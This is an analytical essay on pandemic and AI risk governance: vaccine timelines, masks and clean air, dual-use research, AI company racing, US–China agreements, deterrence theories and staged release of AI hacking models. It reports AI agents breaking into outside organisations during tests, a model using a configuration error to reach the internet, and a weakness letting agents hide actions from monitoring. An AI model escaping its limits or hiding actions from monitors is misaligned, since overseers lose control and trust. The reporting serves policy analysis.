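In 2021 the G7 countries backed the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine to win approval took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Scientists can now design a vaccine in about a day, and most of the remaining time goes to testing, approval and manufacturing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, is trying to save time by developing vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance.

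Esvelt thinks 100 days would still be too slow for a deliberate attack. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a virus released in several airports would spread much faster. The 100 days also cover only the time until a vaccine is ready for use, and producing and distributing billions of doses takes longer.

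This argument is strong for viruses as contagious as omicron, but weaker for ones that spread more slowly. If other measures lengthen the doubling time from five days to ten, a vaccine that arrives after 100 days can still protect nearly everyone. Developing a vaccine faster is therefore more useful to a country that can also slow the spread.

American funding has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines do not protect well against upper airway infections. But they are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus, and the 100-day goal depends on that speed.

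### Masks and clean air

Masks, filters and germ-killing lights work even when nobody knows which germ is spreading, so a country can have them in place before an attack. An attacker who learns how a vaccine works may be able to design a virus that evades it, but designing one that gets through a good filter is much harder.

Esvelt gives priority to the people who keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going, about 10 percent of the US population. To keep working during a very deadly pandemic, these workers would need masks they trusted. He favours a comfortable powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a mask, but says no version is yet protective and affordable enough. Simpler reusable respirators are already on sale. Buying one for each of 34 million essential workers at $40 apiece would cost about $1.4 billion, but no large country is known to have a stockpile that large.

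Cleaner indoor air would protect everyone else. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter it, or use a short wavelength of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears safe for people. Esvelt wrote that overhead lamps could remove more than 90 percent of germs in the air and on surfaces within seconds. But few buildings have these lamps, and researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce.

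These measures can stop an outbreak without being perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. For *R* = 3 that is two-thirds. Masks that halve transmission and clean air that halves it again would together prevent three-quarters, which is enough. For *R* = 10 the threshold is 90 percent, so the same two measures would only slow the outbreak.

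Masks and filters threaten rivals less than missile defences do, but a country that protected only its own population might come to see biological weapons as usable. Sharing the equipment widely would reduce rivals' fears and protect more people.

In 2022 Esvelt expected tens of thousands of skilled people to have the information needed to cause a pandemic within a decade. If he was right, protection has to be in place by about 2032. Screening is likely to cover most American DNA orders by then, and early warning could be ready if governments pay for it. Masks and clean air are furthest behind, even though the plan relies on them to end the danger.

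### Research that creates the danger

Work intended to protect people from pandemics can also show others how to start one. Esvelt's main example is research that collects animal viruses, tests which could spread among people and publishes the results. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development launched a $125 million programme to find new viruses in animals, but closed it early, in 2023, after critics raised safety concerns. Supporters of this research say it shows where people are at risk and helps vaccine developers prepare.

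Esvelt tried to weigh the benefit of identifying pandemic-capable viruses against the danger. He cited estimates that nature contains more than 100 times as many of these viruses as there are severe pandemics in a typical century. Any one of them therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a natural pandemic in a century, or about 0.01 percent a year. He guessed that once scientists had publicly identified such a virus, there was a 1 percent chance each year that someone would deliberately release it. On these figures, identifying a virus would kill about 100 people for every one it saved, even if it always prevented the natural outbreak.

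The 1 percent figure is a guess, but it would have to be about 100 times too high for the two risks to be equal. A better objection is that the calculation leaves out a benefit, since studying one virus may help protect against its relatives. Esvelt answers that vaccine research doesn't need the few experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He proposes banning only those experiments, through a treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban.

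Such a treaty would be hard to verify, because other countries cannot detect a virus experiment from outside. Esvelt thinks the treaty would only have to stop reputable scientists from publishing, since nobody would believe a terrorist's claim to have found a pandemic virus. This approach might work against people who depend on others' discoveries, but it would not restrain a secret state programme.

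Public warnings can also spread dangerous knowledge. Esvelt wants scientists who discover a threat to privately tell the people who run screening systems. This resembles computer security, where researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The Microsoft-led team did much the same and also restricted access to its most sensitive data.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in Science called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The scientists thought creating them was at least a decade away and would take major technical advances. Some of the group had hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

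Publicising the danger of mirror bacteria made more sense than publicising a virus that thousands of people could soon make. Nobody could quickly use the warning to make mirror bacteria, and private advice wouldn't have reached every laboratory whose work might lead to them. Little is lost by not making them, because companies hoping to use mirror molecules as medicines can produce those chemically, without creating a living organism. The call for restraint has no legal force, but it came before any company or army had a mirror bacterium to give up.

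## Competition among AI developers and between the United States and China

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already have customers, investors and rivals, whereas the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had no product to give up. Most of the leading companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their main foreign competitors are Chinese. A company that wants to slow down has to consider what its competitors will do and what its government will say about China.

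### How companies race

Unlike states in an arms race, which mostly fear attack, companies fear losing money and staff. Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, so developers depend on investors who want a share of the winner. Customers can often switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code. In February 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, a day after Google announced its own chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance".

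Employees move between rivals and take their knowledge with them, so one developer rarely stays ahead for long. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. This movement can also favour caution. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in 2024 and joined Anthropic. He complained publicly that safety at OpenAI had come second to products.

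Governments also treat leading companies as national assets. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

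Governments can impose rules on all the competing AI companies in their territory at once, as they can with DNA suppliers. No authority can do this to the United States and China. If the US government declines to impose rules on American companies because it fears China, those companies will also be competing without common rules.

### Safety promises under pressure

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

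Both policies mention competitors explicitly, which is better evidence than outsiders usually have that competition affects safety. Anthropic's new condition matches the model of racing teams, in which only a team with a large lead can be fully safe and still expect to win. But in a close race no company has such a lead, so under this rule nobody would stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. It might have abandoned its old pledge when a pause became expensive, but that pledge at least did not depend on what rivals were doing.

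Events in July 2026 are evidence for the opposing view. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI said it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits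 in internal tests.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

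The companies stopped without waiting for their rivals. But an escaped agent exposes a company to lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so pausing may also have been good business. Companies have less of a business reason to pause over dangers that have not yet appeared or that would fall mostly on other people.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after ending its August hold. If the best models double in capability, by some measure, every four months, and one company stops for two weeks while its rivals continue, their capability relative to its own rises by about 8 percent. If it stops for six months, their relative capability almost triples. Competition may therefore allow companies to pause for repairs, but not for as long as a hard safety problem could require.

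### Attempts to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

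Hosting evaluators barely slows a company down, which may be why two rivals could promise it within days. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Companies that privately agreed to delay their products could also break competition law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

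The government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all artificial intelligence, although most researchers use the word for AI far beyond human ability. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the accord's four layers:

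- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they enter systems they should not;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The signatories later agreed to have the internal team and the auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January.

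No agency can fine a signatory for breaking the accord. Arnold & Porter notes that a company that fails to keep a public promise could still face a lawsuit for deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, action by the securities regulator. Those risks give the accord some force, mainly against a company that misleads people about its controls, but one that openly withdrew would be much harder to punish.

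The accord also does not slow anyone down, since it requires no pause when an auditor finds a serious problem and sets no limit on training. Its main value may be the information it could provide. In a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if the others did, companies need credible evidence of what the others are doing. Auditors could supply that evidence if they published comparable findings.

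Washington has not always helped AI developers judge whether their rivals are following the rules, which is hard to do without being able to read them. In August the White House met leading AI companies to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy of the rules.

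### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called these the countries' first AI dialogue, but officials from both countries had already met in Geneva in 2024, under the previous American administration, to discuss AI risks.

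After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

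A direct line between the American and Chinese governments could be useful if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China. The Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate. In an early call, American officials could identify the agent, admit the mistake and help the victims shut it out. The Chinese government might doubt this explanation, though, because a government planning a real attack might make the same call. Regular contact beforehand, including about minor incidents, would make the explanation easier to believe.

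Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Korea Times reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI at the summit and that Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good, though he did not say which guardrails.

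Bessent then described a more specific understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Its scope is also uncertain, because Bessent referred in the same interview to both "any military decisions" and "major" military operations. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put it in writing.

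| Commitment | Parties | Outside checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, within the access each company gives them | Damage to the company's reputation |
| White House accord | Six American companies | An auditor that each company hires | No set penalty, but possible lawsuits over false claims |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | None announced | None announced |
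| Human involvement in military decisions | Trump and Xi, orally | None | None |

None of these commitments limits how capable a model anyone may build. Such a limit is unlikely for now because Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some members of Congress want far more regulation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

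### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, which treats a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, starts from two beliefs held by supporters of racing, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a race is a terrible idea.

According to this argument, a new AI system would give the leader a decisive advantage only if it could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. Perfect security would make war more likely because the rival could not steal the technology instead. If security were poor, the rival might not need to attack, but the leader would lose its advantage and therefore its reason to race.

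The leader in an AI race would still have to control its system, even if it avoided war. Its advantage would be decisive only if capabilities improved so suddenly that rivals could not keep up, which would also leave the least time to test controls. If the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American project meant to protect democracy could make a coup much easier.

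The argument is strong against anyone who holds both beliefs. It is weaker if AI improves gradually, because several countries could then stay roughly level. Companies and governments might still cut corners to stay ahead, even if no one expected a final victory or feared a final defeat. Leaders can also act on a false belief in a decisive advantage, as Europe's leaders did in 1914.

The claim that restraint needs only modest trust is less secure. The paper's table, as printed, gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a rival that races. On the usual reading, each side then does best by holding back no matter what the other does, so there is no dilemma. Swapping the two numbers gives the game the text describes, in which a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. In that game, holding back is the better choice if the rival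 has more than an 11 percent chance of holding back.

That low threshold depends on invented numbers. If being at a rival's mercy is much worse than a race, so that holding back alone is worth −40 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 84 percent. An example in the paper also requires high confidence. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally disastrous, a government that cares only about its survival builds it. For that government to hold back, inspectors would have to convince it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent.

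Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of tyranny at home. If these raised the danger of going ahead from 10 to 40 percent, the United States could hold back even if it thought China had a 30 percent chance of cheating. The case for restraint thus depends less on the structure of the game than on how dangerous leaders think a race is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

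Verification is the other weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But companies already build them for commercial models, and satellites can't show what a computer is training, just as they couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. They propose adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features in the chips. These might make an agreement workable, but it would also have to stop companies from building what may be their most valuable products.

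### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see the same danger but expect fear to restrain governments that do not trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country's bid for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether the bid succeeds or the country loses control of the system. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting the training or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centres. If every government expects this, none will bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep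 it stable, the paper recommends that governments tell rivals in advance how a response would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make the centres more transparent.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests, because losing a project to sabotage is a much smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation. If a successful project is worth ten times what a country would lose to sabotage, the attempt is worthwhile unless the saboteurs have more than a 91 percent chance of succeeding. If the harm from nuclear retaliation would be a hundred times the gain from an attack, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. Sabotage could also start a wider war, which would increase the penalty. But the war would harm the saboteur too, making the threat less believable.

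Past sabotage has seldom been that reliable. Stuxnet destroyed about a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran soon replaced them. A data centre would take longer to rebuild because it needs scarce chips, but saboteurs would also have to deal with copies of the model stored elsewhere. Governments have also hesitated to attack large rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this even though China was far weaker, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

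Other critics have focused on how well rivals can observe each other's AI development. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a breakthrough or attack in response to one that had not happened. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, also doubted in 2025 that mutual sabotage would be stable, since a state could not be sure when its rival had gone too far or whether an attack would stop the rival. Nuclear deterrence also had unclear lines, but most of them concerned visible acts such as moving troops, whereas a training run that will produce a dangerous system may look like any other until late in the run.

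The recommended transparency also conflicts with the threat of sabotage, because a government that shows rivals its data centres gives them a list of targets. This is a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's problem with inspection. Iran buried its nuclear plants and restricted inspectors after repeated attacks. Governments that expected sabotage would probably hide and disperse their AI projects too, and rivals are most likely to misjudge each other when projects are hidden and dispersed.

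The theory is more convincing as a warning. A government that announced a bid for permanent dominance would give others a strong reason to interfere, even if the interference had only a moderate chance of success. Some interference is likely in any case, because states already spy on each other's companies. But the threat of it has not visibly slowed any company so far. According to VOA, Wang wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were, and that researchers had to leave the "default path".

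### Whether there is a race at all

Some scholars think the comparison with arms races is mistaken. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it accounted for a small part of defence budgets. He still worried that armed forces would field unsafe systems to avoid falling behind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence.

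Being first matters less if a country gains more from using AI throughout its economy than from inventing the best model. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI progresses gradually, advances would spread across borders and a country behind the frontier could stay competitive. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the usual American aim of keeping a general technological lead. When they wrote in 2024, they thought American policy had not adopted such a race.

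A build-up is an arms race when it mainly responds to a rival's, and Richardson's equations can show how large that response is. In the example of two identical countries described earlier, with *a* = 1 and *g* = 10, each country would keep 10 units even if the other disarmed completely. If the reaction strength is 0.2, both settle at 12.5 units, so one-fifth of each build-up is a response to the rival. If it is 0.8, both settle at 50, and that share rises to four-fifths.

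AI companies would build strong models even without competitors, because customers pay for them. But Anthropic's policy suggests that rivals affect how carefully it builds them, and Altman's reply to Amodei suggests that OpenAI also cares what others do. So the companies seem to be in something close to a race in safety standards, even if their investment is mostly commercial. There is less evidence that the two governments are racing. Bessent says China has ordered few of the advanced American chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own, and he thinks China is probably many years behind. Such an effort to become independent of American suppliers is partly a response to American controls, but it does not show that China is racing to superintelligence.

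Governments can start an arms race because they wrongly believe they are already in one. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the United States was already ahead. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up in turn. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could have a similar effect by encouraging governments to cut corners and making cooperation look naive. Avoiding the word "race" does not end a real rivalry, but people can ask for evidence about the rival before arguing that there is no time for precautions.

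The most common objection to slowing down is that less careful developers would take the lead. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, and Anthropic's revised policy is consistent with it. However, every developer can believe that the others are less careful, and most probably do. The July incidents involved models from two of the companies that talk most about safety, so a developer's good intentions are poor evidence that it can control its models.

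The argument also justifies a lead only if the leader uses it to improve safety. A company that uses a six-month lead only to extend it to nine months makes nobody safer. American officials have mostly described the lead over China as something to keep. If China really is many years behind in chips, the United States has more room for caution than talk of a close race implies. In that case, a rule that bound all American developers for a few months would reduce the lead only slightly, and the main obstacle to it would be US domestic politics.

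## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading before defenders are ready

An AI developer with a lead can use it to protect other people before its rivals catch up. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried this with models that could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Both companies gave selected defenders access to these abilities before the public. The policy works only if defenders can fix their software before attackers get an equally capable model.

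### Who got access first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

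Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive work, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. Confidentiality agreements at first restricted what partners could share about the flaws. Anthropic loosened the agreements about a month later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

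In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, about one in a thousand had access. On 6 October the company opened a larger programme in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

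OpenAI also divides defenders into levels. Approved users of its Daybreak programme pass identity checks and accept monitoring and legal limits on what they do. The basic level, Daybreak Blue, gives them a general model with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in a company test of advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits, the specialised model completed 95 percent and the general model on Daybreak Blue completed 2 percent.

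GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came with tighter limits. OpenAI had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Everyone else got a version with safeguards that OpenAI expected would also block some legitimate defensive work.

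Hugging Face was among those left out. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, it defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

The companies also have commercial reasons to release models this way. ITPro notes that some people see Anthropic's caution as partly marketing, and Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue. The danger can still be real, but these motives are a reason to look at how many flaws people have fixed, as well as how many the models have found.

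### Finding flaws and fixing them

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
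| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The projects had fixed about 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But maintainers are often volunteers, and several said they were overloaded. Some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to fix. If that average covers only the flaws already fixed, it leaves out the slowest ones.

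Organisations with paid staff can move faster. Companies using another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

### How long the head start lasts

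Attackers can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) are public, and run them where no developer can monitor their use. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones is a rough measure of the defenders' head start. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

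That figure covers general ability. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models and estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The stronger of the two, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, came out in June. It matched closed models from February on short tasks, but only a closed model from the previous November on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October.

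These lags may not predict how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, because AISI considered the model one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, or about eight to 14 months after the April announcement.

However, a weaker model may sometimes succeed where it usually fails. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders,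 though, and defenders of a real network might detect the early failures.

The head start is also shorter for organisations that get access late. A partner that joined in June lost two months of it, and a security team that had to wait for the October programme lost six.

### From a fix to a protected computer

A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches estimated in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using. About 8 percent were still open after a year.

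Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers do. Fixing a flaw takes two months, and users install the fix at a steady rate over the next four.

| Defenders find the flaw | Fix ready | Fix installed everywhere | Computers still exposed at month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | Month 2 | Month 6 | 25% |
| After 1 month | Month 3 | Month 7 | 50% |
| After 2 months | Month 4 | Month 8 | 75% |
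| After 3 months | Month 5 | Month 9 | 100% |

A five-month lead is too short to protect every computer, even from a flaw that defenders find on the first day. If users installed fixes in two months instead of four, five months would be enough for any flaw found in the first month. Faster installation would help as much as two extra months of lead, and would not depend on any rival holding back.

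The example also favors defenders too much, because it assumes that attackers can't do anything until month five. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can use that to build an exploit. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned 18 recent Firefox fixes into eight working exploits, and 21 fixes to the core of Windows into eight exploit chains that gave full control of the machine. Attackers may not need a frontier model for this. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

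The flaw that defenders found on the first day leaves the average computer exposed for about four days if attackers can exploit it only from month five. If they can exploit it as soon as the fix appears in month two, the average is two months. The head start therefore helps defenders find flaws first, but gives much less protection while users are installing the fixes.

### Whether more effort favours attack or defence

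In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides keep investing in the same technology, the extra investment may first favour attack and later favour defence. For example, when armies are small, an invader can find gaps in a long border. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border, and further growth on both sides no longer helps the invader.

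Software may work the same way because a program has a limited number of flaws. Suppose it has 100, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it alone has found. If each side finds 10 percent, the attacker has about nine usable flaws. At 50 percent the number rises to 25, and at 90 percent it falls back to nine.

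The fall depends on users installing the fixes. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can use if only some fixes are installed in time.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Every fix installed | 80% of fixes installed | 40% of fixes installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

In this model, better searching on both sides always helps the attacker if users install fewer than half of the fixes in time. An attacker may also need only one flaw to get in, so a fall from 25 flaws to nine could make little difference.

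The evidence so far covers only the early stage of flaw discovery. Mozilla's jump in fixes shows that its software had many undiscovered flaws, but not that they are running out. A wave of critical flaws came to light in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described an exponential rise in known flaws that would take a long time to level off. The best sign that defenders were gaining would be a fall in newly discovered serious flaws while people searched as hard as before. Programmers keep introducing flaws in new code, but they can also use the models to check it before release.

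Software is a favourable case for defenders because one fix can protect millions of computers at almost no extra cost, whereas a better vaccine has to be made and given to each person. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on faster defence in general, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

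### Chips and uranium

Slowing the spread of AI abilities would give defenders more time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, AI companies to guard their models' weights, and developers to block harmful uses. They compare chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments could control to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Smugglers still bring some restricted chips into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in about 140,000 in 2024, although the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

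The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But Chinese companies still released the open models that AISI placed four to seven months behind the frontier. Nobody knows how much shorter the lag would have been without the controls. Even one or two extra months would help defenders if they used the time to install fixes.

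| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms | Chips and data centres | Almost nothing, since a copy is just a file |
| Who can make more | Countries with enrichment plants | A few advanced factories | Anyone with a copy |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as methods improve | One copy |
| Use from abroad | Needs the material itself | Customers can rent chips over the internet | Anyone can download a public model |

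The comparison with uranium works best for training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips. But the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, training an equally capable model would take about 1,200 chips. A government that wanted to keep control of that ability would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

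Chip controls do even less to stop people from using a model that already exists. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was much less capable at that task. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

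### Guarding the weights

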